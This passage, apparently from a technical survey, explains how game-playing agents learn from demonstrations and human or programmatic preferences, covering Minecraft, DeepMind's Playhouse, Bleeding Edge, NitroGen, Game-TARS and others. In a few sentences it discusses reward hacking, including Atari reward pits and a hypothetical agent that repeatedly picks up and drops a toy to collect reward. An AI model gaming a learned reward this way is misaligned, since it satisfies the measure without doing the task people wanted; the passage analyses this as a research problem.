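where b controls how strongly the preference counts. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with L in place of the summed reward, so it needs no separate reward model. The method is a form of direct preference optimisation, which is common in training language models.

At the start, the two goals are the same, so both sums are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the actions of A 1.5 times as likely overall and those of B half as likely. L(A) is then 0.41 and L(B) is −0.69. With b set to 1, the loss falls to 0.29.

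Across 17 tasks, the average relative improvement was 72% for GROOT and 82% for STEVE-1. A few tasks with very low starting points raise these averages. In one of them, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a 517% improvement. GROOT's median improvement was 34%.

GROOT learned more from comparing pairs of its attempts than from imitating the best ones. On one task, adjusting the goal vector to imitate only the better attempts reduced its success rate from 42% to 18%, whereas training on pairs raised it to 57%. In unfamiliar settings, changing only the goal also worked 13.4% better than fine-tuning the whole policy.

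People can supply the preferences, but in most of these experiments a program used the game's own reward to choose the best and worst attempts. Zhao and colleagues left out building tasks because the game provides no reward for them, so their results provide little evidence about whether preferences can teach an agent to build an attractive house.

The method also requires the original policy to succeed at least occasionally. In Ryu and colleagues' tests, GROOT and STEVE-1 never succeeded at the waterfall, pen or house tasks, so there would probably be no good attempts to prefer. People could still say which of two failures was closer to a finished pen, but only if the agent's failures differed in useful ways.

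## A virtual playroom where people instruct and judge agents

BASALT's judges could compare two videos because both agents had attempted the same task in the same world. Between 2020 and 2022, a DeepMind team trained agents for a game in which people invent the tasks as they play, so two episodes may have almost nothing in common. Its annotators judged different moments of a single episode instead of comparing separate clips.

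The game takes place in a simulated home full of toys, furniture and household objects, which a program rearranges at random for each episode. Each player controls a robot that can walk, look around and move objects, and the players talk by typing. The first version, the Playroom, had a single L-shaped room. In 2021 the team expanded it into the Playhouse, which had several rooms.

### Demonstrations made by two people

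One person, the setter, decides what should happen, and another, the solver, does it. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, describe how a recording is made:

1. A program gives the setter a general prompt, such as to ask the other player to bring an object. It may add a condition, such as to refer to objects by colour.
2. The setter looks around the room and makes up an instruction or question that suits what is there.
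3. The solver reads the message and carries out the instruction or types an answer.

The team wrote only 24 basic prompts, but the setters typed 320,144 different messages across 610,608 episodes. The prompts ensured that the recordings covered the skills the team wanted, and the setters supplied the variety and vagueness of ordinary speech. In one episode, the setter asked for the object next to the magenta table, apparently meaning a red aeroplane. The solver lifted a blue keyboard that was also near the table, and the team counted this as a success, though a program that checked only for the aeroplane would have marked it as a failure.

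These recordings show what a player was trying to do as well as what they did, whereas ordinary recordings of play show only the actions. An agent can also learn from them how to be the setter, the player who gives the instructions. In 2020 the team trained one agent for both roles. When it played with a copy of itself, one gave a suitable instruction and the other carried it out correctly in about 40% of episodes.

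For *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) collected about 310,000 five-minute episodes in the Playhouse, or 2.94 years of play. Each episode had about four instructions.

### Learning to imitate the solver

An untrained agent would have done almost nothing that people could reward, so the team began with behavioural cloning. The agent learned to predict the solver's movements and words from the images and messages up to that point.

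Cloning alone worked poorly. In 2020, human judges rated only 20% of the cloned agent's episodes as successful. The team improved on this with an extra loss that helped the network connect words with images. A classifier D receives an image and an instruction, and estimates the probability that they come from the same episode:

loss = −ln D(image, its own instruction) − ln(1 − D(image, another episode's instruction))

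If D gives a probability of 0.9 to the true pair and 0.2 to the mismatched one, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. A solver told to lift a red robot will usually be looking at something red, so the network can reduce this loss by learning what "red" and "robot" look like.

This and a similar loss for naming the objects in view raised the success rate to 37%. Adding adversarial imitation raised it to 47%. The best agent also practised with replays of human setters and reached 57%. In live sessions with people, it succeeded 59% of the time.

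The 2021 agent, called MIA, was trained with only cloning and the image-and-instruction loss, but it had richer recordings and a better network. People who gave it instructions live judged it successful just over 70% of the time, which was 75% of the success rate for humans. It also learned new words quickly. About one hour of demonstrations taught it to "clear" a table or shelf, and less than 12 hours brought it to its best performance at lifting a drum and naming its colour.

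### Marking progress and mistakes

An agent that imitates people also copies their faults, which in these recordings include spelling mistakes, clumsiness and lapses of attention. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) therefore added a second training stage based on human judgement.

People first played as setters with the imitation agent as solver. In some sessions, a second person watched the agent, took control when it was clearly failing, completed the task and handed control back. These recordings included both the agent's mistakes and the corrections.

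Annotators then watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and marked individual moments as good or bad. A moment was good if the solver completed the instruction or came closer to doing so, and bad if the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck and entering the bedroom both deserved good marks, while picking up a different toy deserved a bad one. Annotators also marked the solver's answers and questions.

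The annotators could move backwards and forwards through the video, so their marks didn't have to be corrected for reaction time, unlike GUIDE's live scores. They made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The total is more than 900 times the number of judgements people made for each Atari game in 2017. Most episodes had only one annotator.

### Turning marks into comparisons

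The team thought people would struggle to compare two Playhouse episodes with different rooms, conversations and tasks. Asking a setter to repeat an episode would not have solved this, because long interactions soon diverge even when they start from the same point.

A mark instead gives a preference between what came before it and what came after. If an annotator puts a good mark between two moments, the later moment counts as better. If the mark is bad, the earlier one does. The reward model gives a number U(t), called the utility, to the whole episode up to time t, including the dialogue. For an earlier time t₁ and a later time t₂, the loss depends on the marks between them:

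| Marks between t₁ and t₂ | Loss |
|---|---|
| Good only | −ln σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) |
| Bad only | −ln σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) |
| None | C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² |
| Good and bad | Training ignores the pair |

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the Bradley–Terry probability for a difference of x. The constant C controls how strongly training holds the utility level steady when nobody has marked a change. Abramson and colleagues call this an inter-temporal Bradley–Terry model.

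Suppose the agent picks up the orange duck at 10 seconds and drops it in the wrong room at 20 seconds. The annotator marks the first event as good and the second as bad. The reward model currently gives utilities of 0 at 5 seconds, 1 at 15 seconds and 0.4 at 25 seconds.

- **5 and 15 seconds:** there is one good mark between them. The model gives a probability of σ(1) = 0.73 that the later moment is better, so the loss is 0.31.
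- **15 and 25 seconds:** there is one bad mark between them. The probability that the earlier moment is better is σ(0.6) = 0.65, so the loss is 0.44.
- **5 and 25 seconds:** there is a mark of each kind between them, so this pair adds nothing.

Training on this episode raises the utility at 15 seconds relative to the start and to 25 seconds, but it does not directly determine which of those two has the higher utility.

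The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). In the example, it gets a total of 1 for picking up the duck and −0.6 for dropping it. These add up to 0.4, the difference between the final and initial utilities, so the agent earns nothing by standing still with the duck in its hand.

This could also prevent reward pits like those in the Atari experiments. If stepping back from a ladder lowers the utility as much as approaching it raised it, the two rewards cancel. But the loss does not guarantee this. An agent that kept picking up and dropping the duck would gain 0.4 each time if the reward model gave the same values on every round. This is possible because the utility depends on the whole episode so far, not just on where the duck is now.

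A mark shows more precisely which event mattered than a choice between two clips does, but it is less suited to judging style. An annotator can mark two agents' successful deliveries of a cup as good, but cannot record that one agent moved more gracefully.

### Training on the marks

The reward model started as a copy of the imitation agent, with an extra output for the utility. The team also trained it on artificial failures. In about a third of the training examples, a program replaced the setter's instruction with one from another episode, or replaced the solver's words. If the solver fetched a book and the new instruction asks for a ball, the solver has almost certainly failed.

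The agent then practised with a method called setter replay. A program restored the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's movements and messages, while the agent acted freely. The agent learned from the predicted reward and continued to train on the human demonstrations. A replayed setter cannot respond to what the agent does, so if the agent asks which ball to fetch, it gets no useful answer.

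The team also tried replacing the replays with a second agent that had learned to imitate human setters. In live sessions, solvers trained this way did as well as those trained with replays, but they did worse on difficult instructions.

### How people rated the agents

In the main test, people set tasks for the agent in live five-minute sessions and judged whether it succeeded at each one. The agent trained with feedback succeeded 89% of the time. Abramson and colleagues report this as both 92% and 93% of the human rate, which would put human solvers at about 96%. The feedback agent did significantly better than the imitation agent and finished its tasks sooner. MIA succeeded just over 70% of the time, but this was in an earlier round of judging, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the improvement.

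Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* that people tend to give easier instructions to less capable agents, so live ratings may understate the differences between agents. The team therefore built a fixed set of scenarios. In each one, a program replays a recorded episode up to a chosen point, and then the agent takes over. Annotators watch the result and decide whether the agent succeeded.

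Rankings from these scenarios agreed well with live rankings (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 means identical order). The correlation was 0.64 for automatic tests with scripted goals and 0.46 for how well the agents predicted human actions. As with the Quake agent, accurate prediction of people's actions was a poor guide to how well an agent played.

The team tested the feedback agent on 162 new scenarios chosen from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge the agent. Annotators rated the feedback agent significantly better than the imitation agent on these scenarios too.

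The team then tested whether repeating the cycle would help, using only requests to build towers. Annotators marked 55,000 episodes of the imitation agent, and the team trained a reward model and a new agent on the marks. People then played 66,000 episodes with the new agent, and the team repeated the process with all the marks so far. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the success rates:

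| Solver | Towers built successfully |
|---|---|
| Imitation agent | 28% |
| Agent after one round of feedback | 57% |
| Agent after two rounds of feedback | 72% |
| Human players | 61% |

After two rounds, the agent did better than the average human player, but that is a low standard for such a simple task. On the team's original scenarios, average players scored about 73%, while experts came close to 100%. Some players were clumsy with the controls or misread the instructions, and some annotators failed people for minor faults.

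It is also unclear why the second round helped. It provided comparisons of the new agent's behaviour, which the Atari experiments suggest is important, and more than doubled the number of marked episodes. The team did not collect another 66,000 episodes from the original agent, which would have separated these effects.

### Why feedback helped

Google DeepMind's explanation is that imitation treats every moment as equally important, whereas achieving a goal depends on getting certain movements and decisions right. The 2021 recordings give this some support, since players were idle 69% of the time on average, and cloning gives an idle step as much weight as the step where the player grasps the right object. The BASALT agents had a similar problem with pouring water.

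On an automatic test of placing one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Reinforcement learning on the predicted reward then roughly doubled its success rate. Even a cloned agent with 165 million parameters did worse than the feedback agent, which had 71 million.

But reinforcement learning also lets an agent practise, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes. In 2020, adversarial imitation improved the agent from 37% to 47% without any human judgement of its behaviour, even though the agent became worse at predicting human actions. Some of the improvement in 2022 may have the same cause.

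The choice of reward made a large difference, so practice alone cannot explain all of the results. Agents that practised with scripted rewards for six simple tasks did well on those tasks but scored poorly on instructions from people. An agent trained with a reward model that predicted the annotators' marks directly did better than the imitation agent, but significantly worse than the one trained on comparisons between moments.

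These results show that the marks were useful, but they do not separate Google DeepMind's explanation from other possible ones. A more direct test would be to train another agent to imitate the same demonstrations, with extra weight on important moments, such as picking up the requested object. If that agent caught up with the feedback agent, unequal weighting would explain most of the gain. A fair comparison of the human time required would also give the imitation agent as many extra hours of demonstrations as people spent giving feedback, since more demonstrations had improved it in 2021.

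### Limits of the method

Feedback improved movement tasks much more than it improved spoken answers, possibly because the team gave movements five times as much weight as words during reinforcement learning. Setter replay also gave the agent little chance to learn from a conversation.

Abramson and colleagues also expect difficulty with long-term goals. Annotators find it easiest to judge immediate progress, and the loss treats every mark as equally important. An agent may therefore avoid an action that usually earns a bad mark, even when it is necessary. For example, if annotators usually give a bad mark for knocking down a tower, the agent may avoid taking one apart to reach the block at the bottom.

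As in the Atari experiments, people also have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes, which is expensive. The project collected more than 25 years of interaction from hundreds of people. The team tested repeated rounds of feedback on only one kind of task.

The results date from 2022. DeepMind's later work on agents that follow instructions led to SIMA, which Google DeepMind (2024) trained and tested on nine commercial games and four research environments. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) includes the Playhouse among the environments it shows.

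## A console game in which preferences select one style of human play

In the Playhouse, a person told the agent what to do. A computer-controlled teammate or opponent in an ordinary game gets no instructions, so the designer has to decide in advance how it will play. Imitation alone gives the designer little control over this. An agent that learns from recordings of ordinary players picks up all their habits, including the mistakes of novices and the behavior of people who deliberately spoil the match. As Jelley, Cao and colleagues explain on their project page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, a larger network and more recordings give the agent more knowledge of the game but no means of telling expert play from novice play.

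Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, tested whether preferences can select one style of human play. They adapted the procedure used to train large language models. A language model first learns to predict text of every quality, then trains on chosen examples of good answers, and finally trains on preferences between its own answers. The researchers used recordings of people playing Bleeding Edge instead of text. Bleeding Edge is an online game for two teams of four, released on the Xbox One in 2020.

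Jelley and colleagues revised the paper in December 2025, adding Amos Storkey as an author. In the 2024 version, they study how well each stage of the language-model procedure works for a game agent. The revision is a position paper in which they argue that agents in general should be trained like language models, with the Bleeding Edge experiment as a proof of concept. The figures below come from the 2024 version.

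### Three ways off an island

On the game's Skygarden map, each team starts on its own small island, at one of four nearby points. To join the fight, a player runs across the island to one of three jumppads, ramps that launch the player onto different parts of the main island. The best choice depends on where the opponents are, so players in the recordings use all three, most often the middle one.

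The researchers wanted each agent to always take the same jumppad, so they trained some to take the left one and others the right. A player who goes straight to the jumppad gets there in about 10 seconds, but an agent that presses buttons at random never reaches it, so it could not learn by trial and error.

The agent saw only the screen image, ten times a second, and controlled the same 12 buttons and two joysticks as a player. The table shows what it learned from at each stage.

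| Stage | Training material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of all players | 9,875 hours of recorded play | Reached a jumppad in 56% of runs, most often the middle one |
| Fine-tuning on chosen demonstrations | 300 human runs, 100 to each jumppad | Reached a jumppad in 89% of runs, spread more evenly over the three |
| Fine-tuning on the agent's own best runs | The top 20% of its runs, as ranked by a reward model | Favoured the wanted jumppad, but not reliably |
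| Reinforcement learning | 9,600 new runs, scored by the reward model | Reached the wanted jumppad in nearly every run |

### Learning from everyone, then from a few

The recordings came from 8,788 matches played between September 2020 and October 2022 and contain 71,940 individual trajectories, averaging about eight minutes each. The policy, a network with 103 million parameters, learned by behavioural cloning to predict each player's button presses and joystick movements from the last 32 images, or about three seconds of play. The researchers left out steps in which the player did nothing.

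This agent failed to reach any jumppad in 44% of its 1,000 test runs. Jelley and colleagues attribute much of this to differences between the recordings and the test. The recordings show all thirteen of the game's characters, often in altered costumes, whereas the test used only one, Ninja, in its default look. The agent also started each test with an empty memory, but in the recordings it could see what came before, such as the animation that plays when a character appears.

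The 300 chosen demonstrations all featured Ninja and stopped at the jumppad. At 10 seconds each, they would total 50 minutes, less than 0.01% of the recorded play. Fine-tuning on them cut the failure rate from 44% to 11%.

To find out whether the 9,875 hours were needed, the researchers trained another agent on the 300 demonstrations alone. It failed about 20% of the time and neglected some of the jumppads, even though the demonstrations covered all three equally. Fewer than 10% of its runs ended at the left jumppad, compared with over 30% for the agent that had also learned from the full recordings.

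The two agents also behaved differently after a mistake. When the agent with the broader training missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it, it could turn round and try again. The other agent kept running into the wall. Nobody in the 300 demonstrations missed the jumppad, so they contain no example of how to recover, much like the laps of good driving in Super Tux Kart. The full recordings do contain such examples, because ordinary players sometimes miss. Jelley and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that a designer should not discard recordings of clumsy play.

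### A rule in place of the annotator

The fine-tuned agent then made 2,400 runs. The researchers kept 1,400 of them for testing and used up to 1,000 for training the reward model. No person compared any of them. A program ranked the runs by a rule:

1. A run to the wanted jumppad is better than a run to another jumppad.
2. A run to another jumppad is better than a run that reaches none.
3. Within each of these groups, a shorter run is better.

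The program then turned the ranking into comparisons by pairing every run with every other. A thousand runs give 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, and 15 runs give 105. Many of these pairs add no information, because if the rule puts run A above B and B above C, it always puts A above C as well. A ranking of 1,000 runs contains about 8,500 bits of information, however many pairs a program makes from it.

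The reward model gave each run a single score, rather than scoring each moment as in the Atari experiments. It processed the run with the fine-tuned agent's network, topped by a small new network that learned from the comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers penalised very large scores during training and afterwards rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1.

When trained on about 100 comparisons, the reward model predicted the rule's answer on the test runs more than 90% of the time, and its accuracy reached 100% when it was trained on all 499,500. A person could make 100 comparisons of such short runs in less than an hour.

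The researchers also trained reward models that processed the images with a random, untrained network instead of the agent's. These were less accurate at every number of comparisons. When the target was the right-hand jumppad, their accuracy fell with more data to about 20%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Jelley and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to favour short runs from one particular starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right began. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because the test runs came from the same agent, so the same shortcut should have done better than guessing on them too.

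### Why right was harder than left

In the last stage, the agent played and the reward model scored each run when it ended. The policy learned by REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods. For a run with reward r, the loss is

loss = −r × (sum over the run's steps of ln π(a | s))

Lowering this loss makes every action in the run more likely, whether or not that action contributed to the result. The effect is proportional to the reward, so a run with a reward of 0.9 counts three times as much as one with a reward of 0.3. The researchers adjusted only the last part of the network, to preserve what it had learned in earlier training stages. They found no need for the penalty that often keeps a language model close to its earlier behaviour.

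When the left jumppad was the goal, this worked with every reward model tested, including one trained on only 100 comparisons, though more comparisons generally gave better results. It took most of the 9,600 runs, or about a day of play.

After a day of the same training, the agent reached the right jumppad only about 40% of the time, although it looks no harder to reach than the left one. The cause was the earlier fine-tuning, which produced an agent that went left from all four starting points but almost never went right from the two on the right-hand side. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right began at those two points. Half of all episodes started there, and in these the agent hardly ever did what the reward model would have rewarded, so training had almost nothing to strengthen. A 40% success rate is about what one would expect from an agent that had learned to go right only from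 the left-hand starting points.

The researchers confirmed this by applying reinforcement learning to the agent from before the fine-tuning, whose runs were more varied. That agent learned to go left and right about equally well. But its success rate started lower and ended lower, and it learned more slowly, so leaving out the chosen demonstrations was not a good solution either.

To fix this, they added a stage they call preference fine-tuning. The reward model ranks the runs it was trained on, and the agent imitates the best 20% of them before reinforcement learning starts. This stage sped up training for the left jumppad, and training for the right one succeeded only with it. With a reward model trained on all the comparisons, the agent reached the right jumppad nearly every time within the same day of training.

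The comparisons could select only from what the agent already did. *Preference Goal Tuning* had the same limit in Minecraft, where it needed a policy that succeeded at least occasionally. The limit was harder to see in Bleeding Edge, because an overall count of the fine-tuned agent's runs would show many going right. A designer who wants a cautious teammate could face the same difficulty if the agent is cautious on some maps but never on others. In a workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues add that the agent becomes more specialised at every stage, which makes training more efficient but can also make the agent brittle.

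### From a destination to a style

A jumppad is a convenient experimental goal because anyone can check whether the agent reached it, but it is much simpler to choose than a style of play. The rule that ranked the runs could have been used to compute the reward directly. The researchers used it in place of a designer whose wishes are harder to put into code, and they acknowledge that real people's answers would contain mistakes.

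The 2024 experiments also did not test the obvious alternative of fine-tuning an agent on only the 100 demonstrations of players taking the left jumppad. The researchers deliberately used equal numbers of demonstrations for all three jumppads so that the preferences would have something to select. They argue that a designer will often lack enough clean demonstrations of the wanted behaviour, which is plausible for a style that few players have. For the jumppads, though, choosing the right demonstrations might have achieved most of the same result without any comparisons. Preference fine-tuning is itself a form of imitation, in which the agent learns from its own runs instead of a player's.

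The same shortage is why they do not use inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that all the demonstrators were trying to do what the designer wants. Applied to the full recordings, it would look for a reward that explains the behavior of novices, experts and troublemakers together.

A run to a jumppad is also much shorter than an average recording, with about 100 steps instead of nearly 5,000. If the agent received a single reward for a whole match, REINFORCE would strengthen all 5,000 actions alike, including those that had nothing to do with the style. Modern games also often have to run at normal speed. At eight minutes each, 9,600 runs would take one machine nearly eight weeks instead of a day, and 100 comparisons of whole matches would take a person about 27 hours to watch. A designer would probably have to compare shorter clips, which may not show some styles, such as saving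 an ability for the end of a fight.

Jelley and colleagues suggest that annotators could save time by ranking several runs at once, as some developers of language models do. An annotator who ranks five runs supplies ten comparisons, or two per run watched, while an ordinary comparison supplies one for every two runs. They count this as four times as much information, but the ten comparisons are not independent. Five runs can be ordered in 120 ways, so a ranking gives at most 6.9 bits, or about 1.4 per run, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary comparison. The gain is therefore at most a factor of 2.8, before allowing for the extra effort of keeping five runs in mind.

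Unlike some of the 2018 Atari agents, these agents showed no sign of reward hacking when the reward model stayed fixed. The researchers counted the jumppads that the agent actually reached, so reward hacking would have shown up as a low success rate. The agent had little room to find a loophole because the task lasted only 10 seconds, the starting policy already played sensibly, and training changed only part of the network. For harder cases, Jelley and colleagues recommend collecting new comparisons of the exploit and retraining the reward model. They note that the developers of the language model Llama 2 did five such rounds.

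### Whose play and whose choice

These matches came from the game's servers, which saved every match they hosted as a replay file containing the state of the game and every player's controller actions. Players could watch the replays for fun or to improve their skills, and the recordings were also meant to support research. According to Jelley and colleagues, players accepted an end-user licence agreement covering the collection when they first logged in. The researchers had a separate data-sharing agreement with the game's studio and approval from their institution's ethics board. They removed the players' Xbox user IDs when they extracted the data.

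Players influenced the agent only through how they had played. In the first stage, every recorded action counted equally, so someone who played for 100 hours had 100 times the influence of someone who played for one. The researchers then picked the 300 demonstrations and wrote the rule that ranked the runs. By the end, the agent had abandoned the middle jumppad, which players used the most. The procedure has no step for players to learn of this or object to it.

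It hardly matters that players aren't consulted about which jumppad the agent uses. Designers have always decided how the characters in their games behave, and people who agree to be recorded have not been promised a say. The players have a stronger claim to be consulted if the agent later joins their matches as a teammate or an opponent, because its style then affects their own games. Jelley and colleagues write in the workshop version that the source of the preferences matters for understanding any bias in the result, though they do not discuss asking players.

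If 100 comparisons are enough for a simple choice, a few dozen players could supply them in minutes. A vote like Pref-GUIDE's would favour the majority, but the studio could instead train several agents from the same recordings, one for each popular style, and let players choose between them. For each new style, the studio could reuse the result of the imitation stage, which took four days on eight graphics cards in this experiment, and repeat only the later stages, which took about a day of computing.

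### Human-likeness without preferences

Some recent work aims for human-like play in general, without selecting a style. The agent in *Pixels to Play* is meant to serve in roles such as teammate, tester and personalised live-streamer, and it learns entirely by behavioural cloning. *Learning to play* (2025) describes earlier work in which Farhang and colleagues produced human-like behaviour with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed collection of recordings. Their agent received an engineered description of the game's state instead of the screen image.

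Human-likeness and style are separate goals. A novice who runs into a wall and a player who abandons the team are both behaving like humans. An agent that reproduced the whole range of players would pass as human but still be a poor teammate much of the time. Preferences could help, since annotators can favor play that is both human-like and competent. The BASALT judges compared agents for human-likeness, but only after training.

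The Bleeding Edge procedure also requires thousands of hours of recorded play, which a studio won't have if it wants characters ready for a game's release. Jelley and colleagues suggest starting from a model trained on similar games, which is possible in principle because their agent uses only screen images and controller actions.

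## Agents trained on recordings of many games

The Bleeding Edge agent learned from recordings of a single game. In 2025 and 2026 several groups trained agents on many games, hoping the agents could play a new game with little or no extra data. Most relied on behavioural cloning, and they got their demonstrations in three main ways.

A developer who pays people to play can choose the games, record every input exactly and ask the players for extra information, but every hour costs money. Shared datasets spread that cost, because later projects can reuse the recordings. Malyshau's 475 hours of Quake, for example, came from the public dataset used to train an agent called P2P. Public videos are plentiful, but most do not show which buttons the player pressed. VPT's developers paid for recordings of Minecraft to train a network that could infer the actions, but doing the same for a thousand games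 would be expensive.

### Reading the controller in a video

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, used videos that do show the buttons. Some players add an input overlay to their videos, which is a small picture of a gamepad that lights up each button as they press it. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, were the main early users, but casual players now use overlays too. The team collected 38,739 of these videos from 818 people, or 71,000 hours in total. A program then extracted the actions in three steps:

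1. It finds the gamepad. The program takes 25 images from each video and compares them with about 300 pictures of common controllers. It looks for distinctive points that appear in both, and accepts a match only if at least 20 of them line up.
2. It reads the gamepad. A network looks at the gamepad in two consecutive images and outputs which buttons are down and where each joystick is on an 11 × 11 grid. The network learned this from 8 million artificial examples, which the team made by drawing gamepads with random inputs over game images.
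3. It discards idle play. The program keeps only stretches in which the player was doing something in at least half of the time steps. This left 55% of the material, or about 40,000 hours. An agent trained on all 71,000 hours did nothing too often.

The team also covered the image of the gamepad in the training videos. Otherwise the agent could have learned to copy the button presses from that image, which is missing when the agent plays.

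To measure the errors, Magne and colleagues recorded six games with both an overlay and the true inputs. The program read the buttons correctly in 96% of frames on average. For the joysticks, its R² was 0.84, so a typical error was about 0.4 of the joystick's standard deviation. The button figure is a weak test for rarely used buttons, because a program that never detects a button pressed in 2% of frames is still correct in the other 98%.

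Some errors come from the videos themselves. Overlays show each input slightly late, and live chats or subscription prompts cover parts of the screen. Players also change their button settings, so the same button may mean "jump" in one video and "attack" in another.

The dataset covers more than 1,000 games, but very unevenly. Only 846 of them have more than one hour of recordings, while fifteen have over 1,000 hours each and together make up more than a third of the total. Action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours and platform games for 18%. Strategy games and others that people play with a keyboard are scarce.

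### How NitroGen chooses an action

NitroGen has about 500 million parameters. It receives a single screen image and outputs the next 16 actions. Giving it earlier images as well did not improve its play.

It learns by a form of cloning called flow matching, which avoids a weakness of the squared-distance loss. Suppose half the players steer left round a tree (−1) and half steer right (+1). The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0, which sends the agent into the tree. Flow matching instead trains the network to turn random numbers into an action that a player might have taken. During training, a program mixes a recorded action a with random noise ε:

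mixture = (1 − t)ε + ta

The value of t ranges from 0, which gives pure noise, to 1, which gives the recorded action. The network receives the image, the mixture and t, and learns to predict a − ε, the recorded action minus the noise. If the action is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25, the mixture is −0.1 and the network should predict 1.2.

When the agent plays, it starts from new noise and moves that noise in the predicted direction in 16 small steps. Depending on the noise, the agent can steer left or right, but it should rarely steer between the two.

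### What the 52% gain is relative to

Magne and colleagues first tested NitroGen without further training on 30 tasks in ten commercial games, such as beating a boss or reaching a place. The agent made five attempts at each task, and people judged whether it succeeded. It completed some tasks in many of the games, including games whose levels change with each playthrough.

The reported gain of up to 52% comes from another experiment. The team left one game out of the training data, then fine-tuned NitroGen on a limited number of recordings of that game. They compared it with a network of the same design, trained from scratch only on those recordings with the same amount of computing. The 52% is the relative difference between the two agents' success rates. If the agent trained from scratch won 40% of its fights, a 52% gain would mean that the fine-tuned agent won about 61%, not 92%.

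With 30 hours of recordings from a 3D action role-playing game, the gain was largest for combat, at 52%, compared with 25% for navigation and 5% for tasks that depended on the game's own rules. Averaged across different amounts of data, the gain was 25% in that game and 10% in a dungeon game seen from above. Fighting and moving around are similar in many action games, so recordings of other games help with them, but those recordings contain little about rules that only one game has. In the abstract of the conference version, Magne and colleagues added "when fine-tuned" to the sentence reporting the gain, which makes clear that the gain requires fine-tuning.

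Malyshau tested the released NitroGen on the first level of Quake without fine-tuning. In five two-minute attempts, it never finished the level or killed an enemy, and it usually got no further than the first few landmarks. However, NitroGen outputs gamepad actions, so Malyshau had to write his own conversion to keyboard and mouse controls, which didn't include jumping. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well NitroGen plays gamepad games.

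### Players who think aloud

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) describes an agent trained on more than 20,000 hours of play, along with other material such as image captions and recordings of ordinary computer use. To collect demonstrations, ByteDance had annotators play with a keyboard and mouse and say what they were thinking at three or more important moments each minute. Speech-recognition software transcribed their words, and a language model tidied up the text. The agent learned to produce actions and also thoughts, but it produced thoughts only at the moments when a player would have stopped to think.

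The recording system logged inputs slightly late, so an image could already show the result of the action paired with it. An agent trained on such pairs learns to recognise what the player has just done instead of deciding what to do next. The developers corrected the timing by tracking the mouse pointer on the screen and matching its movements to the recorded ones. NitroGen's overlays also lag, but its three extraction steps don't correct for the delay.

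A further problem is that over 90% of the steps in these recordings repeat the previous action. An agent can predict nearly all of them by carrying on with whatever it was doing, so the loss gives it little reason to learn when to change. Game-TARS therefore multiplies the loss at each step by

weight = 0.5^(k − 1)

where k is the number of steps in a row, including the current one, with the same action. Suppose a player holds "forward" for ten steps and then jumps. In the ordinary loss, the ten forward steps together count ten times as much as the jump. With these weights they count only about twice as much. NitroGen deals with idle steps by deleting long idle stretches, but Game-TARS keeps them because waiting is sometimes the right action.

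Game-TARS succeeded about twice as often as the previous best agent on a set of Minecraft tasks. Its developers attribute this partly to using raw keyboard and mouse inputs in every game, which gives all the recordings the same format. Raw inputs helped only with a lot of training data. With fewer than 10 billion tokens (small pieces of text, image or action), they did no better than higher-level commands, but the full training set had over 500 billion.

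### Corrections and self-generated practice

P2P, short for Pixels2Play, learned from more than 8,300 hours of recorded keyboard and mouse play. It receives the last 200 screen images, which cover ten seconds of play, and its own earlier actions. According to Malyshau, less than 1% of its annotated data consists of corrections by people, or at most about 83 hours if the share refers to the whole dataset. Even a small number of corrections could have a large effect, as in DAgger, but the Quake test could not measure this effect because P2P differs from the other agents in many other ways.

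In that test, P2P also failed to finish the level in any of five attempts, and once stood still for 34.5 seconds. When Malyshau started the agents from saved points later in the level, P2P got at least as far as the others. The opening of the level, which has doors and a wall button, may have been especially hard for P2P.

SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2025, combines an agent with the company's Gemini model. It follows goals given as text or images, including in 3D games that it was not trained on. It learns first from demonstrations paired with written reasoning, then from practice with rewards that can be checked automatically. It also learns from experience it generates itself, some of it in interactive worlds created by another model, Genie 3. People do not have to play or judge these additional episodes, which reduces cost.

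*Lumine* (2025) describes an agent trained in a single game, Genshin Impact. The agent completed the game's five-hour opening storyline about as efficiently as human players. Without further training, it also completed the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail and 100 minutes of missions in Wuthering Waves. All three are role-playing games with anime-style graphics, so transfer between them is easier than transfer from a role-playing game to a shooter.

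### Sixteen hours of people, then programmed games

*PLAYER-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer demonstrations and relied mainly on practice. It started with Qwen3.5, an existing model that can interpret images and operate a computer, in versions with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters. Its 6,044 demonstrations covered 172 games and came from four public datasets and the team's own recordings. At 0.2 seconds per step, they total only 16.4 hours. Another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, wrote an instruction for each demonstration and an explanation for each step. Game-TARS had people speak while they played because its developers consider it nearly impossible to reconstruct a player's thoughts accurately afterwards.

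The agent then practised in sixteen simple games the team had built. They cover aiming, fighting, driving, navigation and menus, and each has a program that computes a score. Colours, camera angles, layouts and control sensitivity change from one episode to the next so the agent does not learn the look of a particular game. Training ran for 200 rounds of 256 episodes, each up to 50 steps long, which comes to at most about 142 hours of play.

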